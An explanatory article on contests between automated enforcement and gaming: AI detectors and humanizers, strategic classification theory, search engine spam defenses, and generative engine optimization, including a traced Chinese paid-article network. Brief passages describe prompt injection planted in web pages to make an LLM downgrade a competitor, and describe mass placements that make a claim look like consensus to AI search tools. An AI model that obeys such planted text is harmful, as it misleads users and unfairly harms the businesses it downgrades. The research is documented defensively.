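# Arms races between automated rule enforcement and automated rule evasion

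## How automated rules are gamed, and a simple model of it

Search engines, spam filters, employers and auditors rely on software for much of their judging, and the people they judge increasingly use software to get better results. For example, many universities run student essays through AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Students who had used a chatbot began using "humanizers", which reword its output to look like a person's work. In August 2025 Turnitin, a company that sells checking software to universities, added a feature to catch humanized text. *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) described this as the next phase of a long war. According to *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026), humanizers were beating the detectors by June 2026, and so were "autotypers", which enter text into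 a document as if a person were typing it.

### Terms

The *enforcer* is whoever applies the rule by machine, in this case a university, but elsewhere a platform, an insurer or a tax office. The enforcer usually cares about a quality it cannot observe, such as whether a student has learned the material, so it scores a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to go along with that quality. *Gaming* means changing what the rule measures without improving what the enforcer cares about. A student who rewords a chatbot's essay is gaming, while one who studies harder also gets a better grade but does so by learning the material. Constantin blames schools' choice of what to measure more than the tools.

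*Gaming cost* is the money, time or risk it takes for a participant to raise the score by a given amount without real improvement. Many tricks also reach *saturation*, the point at which so many participants use a trick that it no longer helps any of them. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested methods of rewriting web documents to make a large language model (LLM) cite them earlier. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can write, rewrite, summarize and judge documents. Most of the methods did little even when only one participant used them, and the overall gains fell as more of the competing documents used them.

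Some gaming influences the reader without changing the merits of what is being judged. A *prompt injection*, for example, is text in a document that steers the AI meant to judge it. Puerto and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers planted such text in web pages to make an LLM downgrade a competitor.

A *false positive* is an honest participant whom the enforcer wrongly flags, and even a low error rate can produce many of them. Northern Illinois University calculates that if 2.235 million first-year students in the United States each write ten essays without AI, an AI detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag 223,500 of those essays. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported on writers outside universities who say they were wrongly accused after editors turned to these tools.

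### The strategic classification model

Students from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could use that pattern to choose whom to admit, but only until parents heard about it and bought books that no one would read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from this example and turns it into a game with two moves.

The enforcer moves first and publishes a rule, *f*. A participant with true features *x* sees the rule and decides which features, *x′*, to show. Moving from *x* to *x′* costs *c(x, x′)*, and showing one's true features costs nothing. The participant chooses the *x′* that makes

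*f(x′) − c(x, x′)*

as large as possible, where *f(x′)* stands for what the verdict on *x′* is worth. The enforcer foresees this response. It picks the rule whose verdicts, after everyone has responded, most often match the quality that participants started with. Economists know this as a Stackelberg game, one in which the first player commits to a move and the second reacts to it.

In such a game, participants who already pass change nothing. The rest look for the easiest change that would let them pass, and make it only if passing is worth more to them than the effort.

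Once people treat a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it underlies the model. The model quantifies the law by making the extent of the measure's decay depend on *c*.

### A worked example

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and, without gaming, each person's score equals their quality. The enforcer wants to pass everyone of quality 60 or more. A pass is worth 10 to each person, and people who would just break even by faking choose to fake.

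Suppose each faked point costs 1 and a pass is worth 10, so nobody will fake more than 10 points. If the enforcer leaves the cutoff at 60, everyone of quality 50 or above gets through. If it raises the cutoff to 70, a person of quality 60 will fake the 10 points needed, but a person of quality 59 would need 11 and won't try. The higher cutoff therefore passes everyone of quality 60 or above and nobody else, which is the group the enforcer wanted.

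But the selection works only because honest people near the line game the rule too. Someone of quality 65 already deserved to pass but must now fake five points, and fails if they refuse on principle.

The cutoff must be 60 plus 10 divided by the cost of faking a point, so it rises as that cost falls. At a cost of 0.25, the lowest at which the cutoff still fits on the scale, people can fake 40 points and the cutoff must be 100. At 0.2 they can fake 50, and the cutoff would have to be 110, which is off the scale. The best the enforcer can do then is set it at 100, where people of quality 50 to 59 get the same perfect score as everyone else who passes, so the score no longer separates the groups.

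The table sets out these cases and one more. Its last column assumes that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Cost of a faked point | Points people can afford | Cutoff the enforcer needs | Who passes (cutoff at 100 if the needed one is off the scale) | Average spending on faking by people of quality 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 60 and above | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 100 | 60 and above | 5 |
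| 0.2 | 50 | 110 | 50 and above | 4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 160 | everyone | 2 |

Between the first row and the second, the price of faking falls to a quarter of what it was, and deserving people spend four times as much on it. Nearly all of them now have to fake, and most need many more points than before. The enforcer's error rate doesn't change, so an enforcer that tracked only its own accuracy would see nothing wrong. A small drop in price from 0.25 to 0.2 produces the first wrong passes, and one in five of those who get through should have failed. At 0.1 the score is useless, and the enforcer would make fewer mistakes by rejecting everyone (40 per 100 people) than by letting everyone in (60 per 100).

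The exact cutoffs depend on what people do when faking a score would only break even. Hardt and colleagues assume they don't bother, which lowers each cutoff by one point when scores are whole numbers. Braverman and Garg (2020) make the same assumption in a very similar example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Their scores run from 1 to 100, people qualify at 50, and each faked point cancels a third of the benefit of passing. A cutoff of 52 then sorts everyone correctly, though people at 50 and 51 have to fake points to get a pass they had already earned. They also note that no fixed cutoff can sort everyone correctly when the cutoff needed is above the highest possible score.

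In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as what deserving people must spend to pass. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that an enforcer who becomes more accurate against gaming than the ordinary cutoff allows must also increase this burden. They think many enforcers should choose a middle course between ignoring gaming and defeating as much of it as possible. In the example where faking costs 1 a point, a cutoff of 65 would wrongly pass people of quality 55 to 59, but it would cut the average spending of deserving people from 1.25 to about 0.3.

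The burden can fall unevenly. Suppose one group pays 1 for each faked point and another, with less money or worse advice, pays 2. Members of the second group can afford only five faked points, so at a cutoff of 70, those of quality 60 to 64 fail while equally good people in the first group pass. Milli and colleagues show that the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups can widen as the enforcer becomes more accurate.

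Raising the line by as much as people will pay to fake is close to the general solution whenever costs are "separable", which roughly means that every state has its own price and a move costs the difference, as with books. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that learns a nearly optimal rule from labeled examples. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no fast method exists unless P equals NP. They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough guess at what it costs a spammer to change a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when the guess was well off and spammers gamed only a little. However, the gaming was simulated, so we can learn little from the test about what real spammers would have tried next.

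The most doubtful assumption is that both sides know the rule and the costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most of the literature assumes this, and that a rule meant to curb gaming can itself change the later cost of gaming. The history of plagiarism is consistent with that second point. According to Plagiarism Today, detectors largely won the contest against copying from the internet, and students who wanted something more reliable turned to essay mills. Costs also change for reasons outside the arms race. The University of Kentucky warns its teachers that how well AI detectors work changes as AI tools come and go, often within less than a semester.

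Another simplification is that effort never makes anyone better. According to the survey of earlier work in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), most models in this field dealt only with gaming, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2019 model allowed participants to improve. Making a rule a target does no harm if people can satisfy it only by improving.

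### When a signal carries information

A *signal* is something a participant shows that reveals hidden quality to the enforcer because it costs good and bad participants different amounts. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines when education can reveal an applicant's productivity to an employer who cannot see it in advance. Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal costs able people less. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

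In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Education does not affect productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets 1 by skipping school and 2 − *y\** by attending, so they skip it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *y\**/2 by attending, so they attend if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

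If cover letter quality replaces education in the model and everyone gets a writing tool, the signal's survival depends on how far the tool closes the cost gap between the groups, not just on how much it lowers costs. If the tool brings both groups' costs down to *y*/2, both will meet any standard below 2 and neither will meet a higher one, so no standard can separate them. If it instead cuts each group's costs to a tenth, the able group keeps its two-to-one advantage, and a standard between 10 and 20 still separates the groups. Able applicants then spend exactly what they spent before, on letters ten times as elaborate.

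*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies the range between these two cases. In its model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, and weaker applicants start using it for less demanding letters. For some letters, a weak applicant with AI can make improvements with less effort than a strong applicant who still writes by hand, so an employer can't conclude from a slightly better letter that the applicant is stronger. The two groups sometimes submit the same letter. In other cases strong applicants still set themselves apart, but they must produce so much more that the added effort outweighs what AI saved. Evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, lets the employer tell the two groups apart again if the employer can collect enough of it.

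Spence's condition also holds in the scoring example. Reaching the cutoff always costs a person of quality 59 more than a person of quality 60, because the first person has more points to make up. At 0.2 a point the costs are 8.2 and 8, both less than the pass is worth, so the difference keeps neither person out. A difference in costs separates people only if the value of the pass lies between those costs. Fees and random checks are meant to put the value back between them, while secrecy is meant to keep participants from working out what to fake.

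### Four kinds of damage

Gaming can hurt a system of rules in several ways, and they do not always arrive together.

*Lost information* means that the proxy gives the enforcer less information about quality than it used to. With faking at 0.25 a point, the enforcer still passes the right people, but they all score 100, so it can't use the score if it later needs to pick the best ten. *Wrong selections* can follow, meaning that undeserving participants pass or deserving ones fail. An enforcer that loses the information in one proxy may still select well if it has other evidence, but may not if it doesn't. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates that loss for written job applications.

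*Overload from volume* has no counterpart in the model, which assumes that judging takes no effort. In practice somebody has to read what comes in. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were written by AI. It later reopened, saying that it could separate human stories from machine-written ones well enough. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in Schneier on Security, describes this case and the same flood at newspapers, courts, academic journals and legislatures. Those institutions had relied, mostly without planning to, on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. Overload can happen even if nobody cheats, as when a court receives more sincere filings than it can handle because each took only five minutes to write.

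*Burdens on honest participants* include the faking that people near the line must do to get what they already deserve, and the longer letters that strong applicants must write to stand out. They also include the harm a false positive does to the person accused: time spent contesting the charge, a lost job or grade, and a damaged reputation if the appeal fails. Enforcers rarely bear these burdens, and accuracy figures don't measure them.

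## Web search against search engine optimization

Search engines use software to rank pages, and a high rank brings visitors and money. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of raising a page's rank. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO. Much of it is harmless, since clear headings and fast loading help readers too. SEO becomes gaming when it raises a page's rank without making the page more useful to the person searching.

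### Word counts and links

Search engines in the 1990s relied heavily on the words in a page. A page that repeated "cheap flights" often enough could rank high for that search, so site owners repeated it, sometimes in white text on a white background so that the software would read it but visitors would not see it. Google still lists keyword stuffing and hidden text among the practices it treats as spam.

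One defense is to give each additional repetition of a search word less credit, as BM25 does, a scoring formula from the 1990s that many systems still use. On a page of average length, with common settings, a word that appears once adds 1 point to the page's score, before an adjustment for how rare the word is. Ten appearances add 1.96 points, a hundred add 2.17, and the total always stays below 2.2. This makes keyword stuffing less effective, but the page's author still controls everything the formula counts.

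Links are harder to control because other people make most of them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, built a score called PageRank on the idea that a link is a kind of recommendation, and that a recommendation from a much-recommended page should count for more. In its usual form the score of a page *p* is

*PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)*

Here *N* is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L(q)* is the number of links on *q*. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85. A page's PageRank is the share of time a reader would spend on it if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page, so the average PageRank is 1/*N*.

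A *link farm* is a group of pages that exist only to link to a target. Suppose a farm has 1,000 pages, each with a single link, to the target, and no other page links to them. Each farm page has a score of only 0.15/*N*, the first term of the formula, and passes on 85% of it, or 0.1275/*N*. The target receives 127.5/*N* from the farm and has 0.15/*N* of its own, for a total of about 128/*N*, or 128 times the average, even if it doesn't link back.

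The weakness is in the first term, which gives every page 0.15/*N* even if nothing links to it. The farm collects these small amounts in one place. Doubling the number of pages roughly doubles the total, and software can make pages for almost nothing.

### Starting trust from vetted pages

Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen changed that first term in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). In their method, people check a small set of sites by hand, and only those sites get a starting score. They tried it on about 31 million sites, starting from 178 good ones. The formula becomes

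*TR(p) = (1 − d) × v(p) + d × Σ TR(q)/L(q)*

where *v(p)* is 1/*S* for each of the *S* vetted pages and 0 for every other page. The farm pages now start with nothing and receive nothing, so each scores 0. The target gets 0.85 × 1,000 × 0, which is also 0, and another million farm pages would not change that.

The farm's owner now needs a link from a page with some trust. Suppose the web has a million pages and people have vetted 100 of them. Each vetted page starts with 0.15/100, or 0.0015. If one of them carries 50 links, including one to the target, the target gains at least 0.85 × 0.0015/50, or 0.0000255. Under the original formula, the owner would have needed 200 farm pages to supply as much.

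The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which gives people a reason to get good pages to link to their bad ones. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1999), Page, Brin and two colleagues had already considered starting PageRank from chosen pages. They called such versions "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", and thought that buying links on important sites was under control because it costs money. A market in links developed anyway. Google's current rules forbid paying for links that pass on ranking credit, sending someone a product in exchange for a link, and posting links in forum comments to raise a site's rank. Site owners may still sell links as advertising if they add a tag telling Google not to count them.

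Google's best-known response to link schemes was Penguin, an April 2012 update that demoted sites whose links looked manipulative. Google said it would affect about 3% of searches in English. Site owners cannot control who links to them, so some feared that rivals would get them demoted by pointing bad links at their sites. Others had inherited bad links from an SEO firm they no longer employed. Google gave owners a tool for disowning links, but a demoted site could wait many months for Penguin to run again. In 2016 Google made Penguin run continuously and changed it so that it mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the whole site.

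Ignoring suspicious links does less harm when the software is wrong, because the site loses only the credit from those links. But a buyer whose links are ignored can try again, having lost only the purchase price. In December 2022, Google began using SpamBrain, a machine-learning system it had used against spam since 2018, to find sites that buy links and sites that exist to sell them, and to cancel the credit from those links.

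### Mass-produced pages and Panda

A page can also match a search well, sit on a site with real links and still be nearly worthless. By 2010, companies known as content farms were studying what people searched for and paying writers small sums to produce an article for each phrase. The articles had the right words in the right places, and together they drew visitors from thousands of rare searches.

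Google replied in February 2011 with Panda, which it said noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of searches in the United States. Its engineers told Wired that they had asked outside raters questions about sites, such as whether they would trust one with a credit card, and had then built software to reproduce the raters' judgments. Panda rated whole sites, so a large stock of poor articles could lower the rankings of good ones on the same site, which made mass production riskier.

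Google still generally assumes that a page, including a new one, is about as good as the rest of its domain. This lets Google rank a page before it has much evidence about that page, but it also makes space on a respected domain valuable to people whose pages would not rank well elsewhere.

### A year of product reviews

Many product reviewers earn a commission when a reader follows an "affiliate" link and buys something, which gives them a reason to seek a high ranking. Google said in *Improving Product Review ranking, one year on* (2022) that users preferred detailed reviews with evidence of actual testing, and that it had changed its ranking to favor them. But a site can imitate evidence of testing without doing any. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, later accused several large publishers of giving the impression that they had done hands-on tests when they had not. According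 to Search Engine Journal, HouseFresh pointed to an expensive purifier that these publishers praised, although HouseFresh and Consumer Reports had found that cheaper models worked better.

Bevendorff and colleagues followed such reviews for a year. They collected the top 20 results for each of 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. They began in August 2022 and repeated the searches about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. For comparison they used ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a collection of 200 million popular pages with BM25.

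Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with 18% from ChatNoir and 2.35% of the whole collection that ChatNoir searches. Comparing the search engines with the whole collection exaggerates the problem, because most pages in the collection are not reviews. ChatNoir's results are a fairer comparison, although ChatNoir also found fewer reviews, and SEO firms have no reason to target it.

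On average, pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links, more repetitive wording and simpler sentences. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was almost perfect, but this was after averaging thousands of pages at each rank. The researchers could not predict any single page's rank, and they did not test whether adding affiliate links moves a page up.

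The study's main contribution is its record of how search results changed after Google's eleven substantial ranking updates during the period. Pure spam sites often vanished from the results within two weeks of an update. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect, after which the most link-heavy pages in Startpage's results carried far fewer affiliate links. Further drops followed in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, but the researchers could not tell whether Bing had acted against spam or merely benefited from Google's updates. Despite the drops in affiliate spam, the variety of words on the average page declined in all three engines.

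Some of the spam sites had begun as ordinary review sites and then switched to publishing large numbers of pages copied from Amazon's search results. Others had probably changed hands or been hacked. In each case, the new pages could benefit from the reputation the site had built with its earlier content.

Google answered that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the overall quality of its search. According to *Google search result quality getting worse due to 'SEO spam'* (2024), its spokesperson added that the study found Google improving over the year and doing better than its competitors. Both points are right, and they are compatible with the pattern the researchers found, in which spam returned after each update, at a somewhat lower level than before, until the next update pushed it back. HouseFresh itself had written that the product-review updates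 generally helped writers who put in the work.

The study would now be harder to repeat. Its data end before another reviews update in November 2023, as Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* pointed out. Google stopped announcing reviews updates after that one, so outsiders can no longer compare results before and after a known date. Google's rules also treat automated searches that check rankings as spam. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, affecting 5% to 20% of the pages some of them collect.

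### AI-written pages

Language models freed content farms from paying writers even small sums. In March 2024, Google replaced its rules against automatically generated text with a rule against *scaled content abuse*, which means making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users, "no matter how it's created". The rule allows useful pages written with AI, but a company breaks it by paying people to write thousands of useless ones. Google announced the rule together with a change to its main ranking system, and later said that the two had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but it did not publish data that would let others check the figure. Google's rules now also cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers, a change that Search Engine Roundtable (2026) listed among the news of May 2026.

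A rule about purpose suits the evidence better than a ban on AI text would, because detectors make too many mistakes on single pages. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) calculate that if 5% of sites consisted mostly of machine-written text, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be wrong in about one-sixth of its flags, even if it missed no machine-written sites. They instead judge the whole site by running a detector on 15 of its pages and looking at the spread of the scores. This method missed 1.5% of the machine-written sites in a test set, compared with about 15% when it used one page per site, and wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites.

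Publishing more pages thus makes mass producers easier to detect, since each page is another sample of their work. They can respond by spreading the pages over many sites, but Google's rule lists creating multiple sites to hide the scale as a form of abuse.

He and Govindan then applied the method to the live web. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the share of sites made mostly of machine-written text rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. They also ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20. The true shares are probably higher, because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models. The mostly machine-written sites sold goods and services more often than other sites did and tried to keep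 visitors through subscriptions less often, and many had the same owner.

Other counts differ because they cover different pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. It found signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages from July 2026, but on 35% of pages with a date after ChatGPT's launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Graphite, an SEO firm, counted only articles published since 2020 and estimated that about half of new ones have been AI-generated since January 2025. Graphite also found that AI articles do much worse in search than human ones, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

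So search engines seem to keep out a good part of the machine-written web, though far from all of it. These counts don't show whether searchers are worse off, since whether a machine wrote a page doesn't determine whether it is useful. They also aren't a repeat of the 2022–2023 measurements, so they can't show whether Google's product-review results have kept improving.

### Automated demotion and manual penalties

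Google enforces its spam rules mostly with software, which lowers a page's rank or removes it from search results. Where needed, a person reviews the site and can impose a *manual action*, a penalty on some or all of its pages. Reviewers can thus deal with cases that the software misjudges. Google also uses spam reports from users to help develop the software.

Google notifies a site's owner of a manual action and accepts a request to reconsider it. An owner whose site falls in the rankings after a software change gets no notice and has no decision to appeal. The cause of the fall may also be unclear. In March 2026 Google released a spam update three days before a change to its main ranking system, and Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, notes that it was already hard to tell the effects of such changes apart. When owners complained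 about their losses in 2024, Google's public liaison for search said he read their feedback and took it to the search team. According to Search Engine Journal, he added that ranking has to be automated because there are trillions of pages to index.

The fiercest dispute concerns manual actions. Companies had begun to place coupon pages, casino guides and loan reviews on the sites of newspapers and universities, where the pages ranked better than they would have on their own, a practice the industry calls "parasite SEO". In March 2024 Google announced a *site reputation* rule against third-party content that a site hosts mainly to exploit its established rank, and it widened the rule that November. Moving the offending pages elsewhere on the same domain did not help, and Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that doing so might count as evasion and bring broader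 penalties. The rule had visible effects in Germany, where a search for discount codes had returned many news sites but in January 2025 no longer showed third-party content near the top, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025).

Publishers said Google was punishing an ordinary way of earning money. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes sponsored sections and affiliate reviews as normal sources of income for a news organization. A manual action could remove such a section from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google treated publishers fairly and without discrimination. The inquiry fell under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's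 worldwide turnover. Google defended the rule as necessary to fight spam. It also pointed to a German court ruling in its favor (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*, 2025).

Google partly gave way. Since August 30, 2026, its manual actions under this rule have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. For those searches, Google may instead treat the section separately from the rest of the domain, so that a newspaper's casino pages gradually come to rank on their own merits against other casino pages. The penalties still apply outside the EEA, so the same page can rank much higher in Berlin than in Boston. Site owners whose reconsideration requests fail can sometimes go to mediation. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman who welcomed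 the end of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers" and said the Commission would monitor the new one. Google said in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that it remained worried that applying the law too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

Like the later version of Penguin, separation takes away the borrowed advantage without adding a punishment, so a publisher whom Google has misjudged loses less. Parasite pages also lose less, and more slowly, because a separated section does not immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, according to Google.

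The dispute is only partly about error, because the rule depends on why a site hosts a page, and reviewers cannot observe that. Google's reviewers therefore consider whether the page matches the site's design and quality, whether someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and whether copies of it appear elsewhere. In one of Google's examples, a newspaper's coupon section passes because staff helped choose the offers and readers can report problems to the paper. In another, an unsigned article about CBD oils would probably be penalized because it was copied from a marketplace and no other page on the site links to it. A publisher could easily imitate the coupon section's layout, but editorial work takes more effort and makes the section more useful. The rule will do the most good if reviewers give that work more weight than the layout.

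### Ranking when authors respond

Most ranking methods follow the *probability ranking principle*, which orders pages by how likely they are to be relevant to the search. Under standard assumptions, this serves users best when the set of pages is fixed. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017), Ran Ben Basat, Moshe Tennenholtz and Oren Kurland proved that the principle can stop being best when page authors choose what to write in response to the ranking. They also showed that users sometimes do better if the engine adds some randomness to the order.

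Suppose 60 people search for advice on bicycles and 40 for advice on boats, and each reads only the top result. An expert has time to write one page. A page on bicycles would satisfy all 60 readers, and a page on boats would satisfy 36 of the 40. A second author can write only about bicycles and would satisfy 54 of the 60. Both want as many visitors as possible.

If the engine always puts the best page first, the expert writes about bicycles, which bring 60 visitors, rather than boats, which bring 40. The second author's page gets no visitors, the people who want boats find nothing, and 60 people in total get what they need. Now suppose that the engine gives two good pages on the same subject an equal share of the top place. Writing about bicycles would bring the expert only 30 visitors, so the expert writes about boats and gets 40. The second author's page now serves the bicycle readers,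 and 90 people get what they need, 54 of them looking for bicycles and 36 for boats. If the two rules had been tested on the pages the engine already had, the first would have scored higher, since sharing the top place between two bicycle pages satisfies 57 people on average instead of 60.

Authors also copy whatever ranked well before. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) reviews theory and experiments in which such herding makes the available pages more alike. An engine can counter it by *diversifying*, which means giving a page credit for covering something that the pages above it do not. But diversifying can also keep authors changing their pages. When one author fills a gap, another's page may become redundant, which gives that author a reason to change it too. The paper shows that under two widely used diversification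 methods these changes may never stop, and it constructs ranking rules under which they provably can.

These models leave out spam by assuming that authors make only changes that don't harm quality. They also assume that authors know exactly how the engine ranks pages, whereas Google keeps most of its method secret. Their result is still relevant to how engines test a new ranking rule, because a test on a stored collection of pages cannot show what authors will write once the rule is in force.

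## AI search answers and paid promotional networks

AI search tools such as ChatGPT with web search, Google's AI Overviews and Baidu's Wenxin answer a question in prose instead of returning a list of links. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that these tools cite it or recommend what it promotes. Some GEO works much like link farms and content farms did, by supplying software with pages that hardly anyone would choose to read.

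### From retrieved pages to one answer

The tool first decides whether a question needs a web search. If it does, a search engine finds candidate pages and a ranking step chooses the few that an LLM will read. The LLM then writes one answer from them and usually adds citations. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, expresses a page's chance of a citation as a product of three probabilities:

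*P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)*

Suppose the tool searches the web for half of the relevant questions, retrieves a page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 40% of the time after retrieving it. The page is then cited in 2% of answers. A rewrite that raised the citation rate to 60% but lowered the retrieval rate to 6% would reduce that share to 1.8%. Something similar happened in SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents that Martinez describes. Rewriting the main text of pages cut their presence among the top 20 retrieved pages by about 9% and their final citations by 6%.

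A person reading a list of links can check who published each page. An LLM merges the pages, which makes it harder to notice that several came from the same source. Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI center at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, compared GEO to giving an AI a doctored reading room. Lian told a reporter for Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that a claim can look like a consensus if it is repeated on many tidy pages that seem to have different sources. Whoever writes those pages can therefore shape the answer without any access to the LLM. Checking the citations may not help, because the answer can accurately report what a planted page says.

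### Rewriting a page that the LLM already reads

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). By Martinez's account, their test set had 10,000 queries. For each, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results, rewrote one of the five pages, and measured how much of the answer drew on that page, giving less weight to passages later in the answer. Adding quotations raised the page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a gain of about 41% and the source of the "up to 40%" claim that GEO sellers often repeat.

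The gain is large, but the experiment did not test retrieval, because the page was always among the five. The five shares also had to add up to 100%, so one page could gain only if others lost. When the method was adding references, the fifth-ranked source gained 115% and the first-ranked source lost 30%.

C-SEO Bench, which measures how much earlier an LLM cites a page after it is rewritten, gave much less encouraging results. Puerto and colleagues tested nine methods on six kinds of content and found a statistically significant gain in only three of the 54 combinations, all for product descriptions. With a second LLM, they found none. The best method, putting a summary at the top of the page, moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average, but 61% didn't move and 13% fell. Placing a retail page first in the material the LLM reads, without rewriting it, moved it up by 2.77 places.

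The average gain per page fell steadily as more of the ten competing pages used the same method, and it approached zero when all ten did. The final result is mostly to be expected, because ten pages can't all move up. The earlier decline is more informative because it shows that an early user starts losing the advantage as soon as a few rivals copy the method. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified model that publishers competing for citations may keep changing their pages forever.

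Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2024 paper to the choice of measure, since an LLM can write more about a page without citing it any earlier. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the 2024 headline figure already gave less weight to later passages, and the two studies used different LLMs and questions. But neither study suggests that rewriting will help a page that the tool doesn't retrieve. An advertiser who can't get one page retrieved reliably might instead pay for hundreds of pages on sites that the tools already read.

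### A network traced from two articles

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a business that sells this service in China. They invented a company and paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles promoting it. One appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other on 360kuai, a content platform owned by the company behind the search engine 360. The researchers started from the two accounts that published the articles.

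A paid article, which they call a *placement*, has to name the client it promotes. The researchers therefore listed the client names in each account's article titles, dropped famous brands and generic terms, and searched the platforms for the rest. This turned up more accounts, whose titles supplied more names. They later added Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform. An account counted as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions:

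- it promoted at least two clients
- it used the same title as another account for the same client, or a very similar one
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that did so

The search found 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected the articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts and 466,357 placements.

The researchers inferred nearly all of these placements, since they paid for only two articles. Just 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. For the others, the researchers relied on the form of the title, a trained classifier or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels. In another check, of 72 accounts, the checker assigned 65 to the network and considered seven ordinary. The researchers' rule placed 60 of the 65 in the network, but also five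 of the seven ordinary accounts. Seven accounts are too few to give a reliable error rate, so a platform would need a much larger test before it banned anyone on this basis. The researchers also estimate that their search found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that a search by client name could reach.

Almost all (96%) of the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food, liver tablets and loans. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, pornography and other illicit trade. The accounts often looked like news outlets or experts, but the median network account on Bilibili had nine followers. The accounts relied on search engines and AI tools to find their articles.

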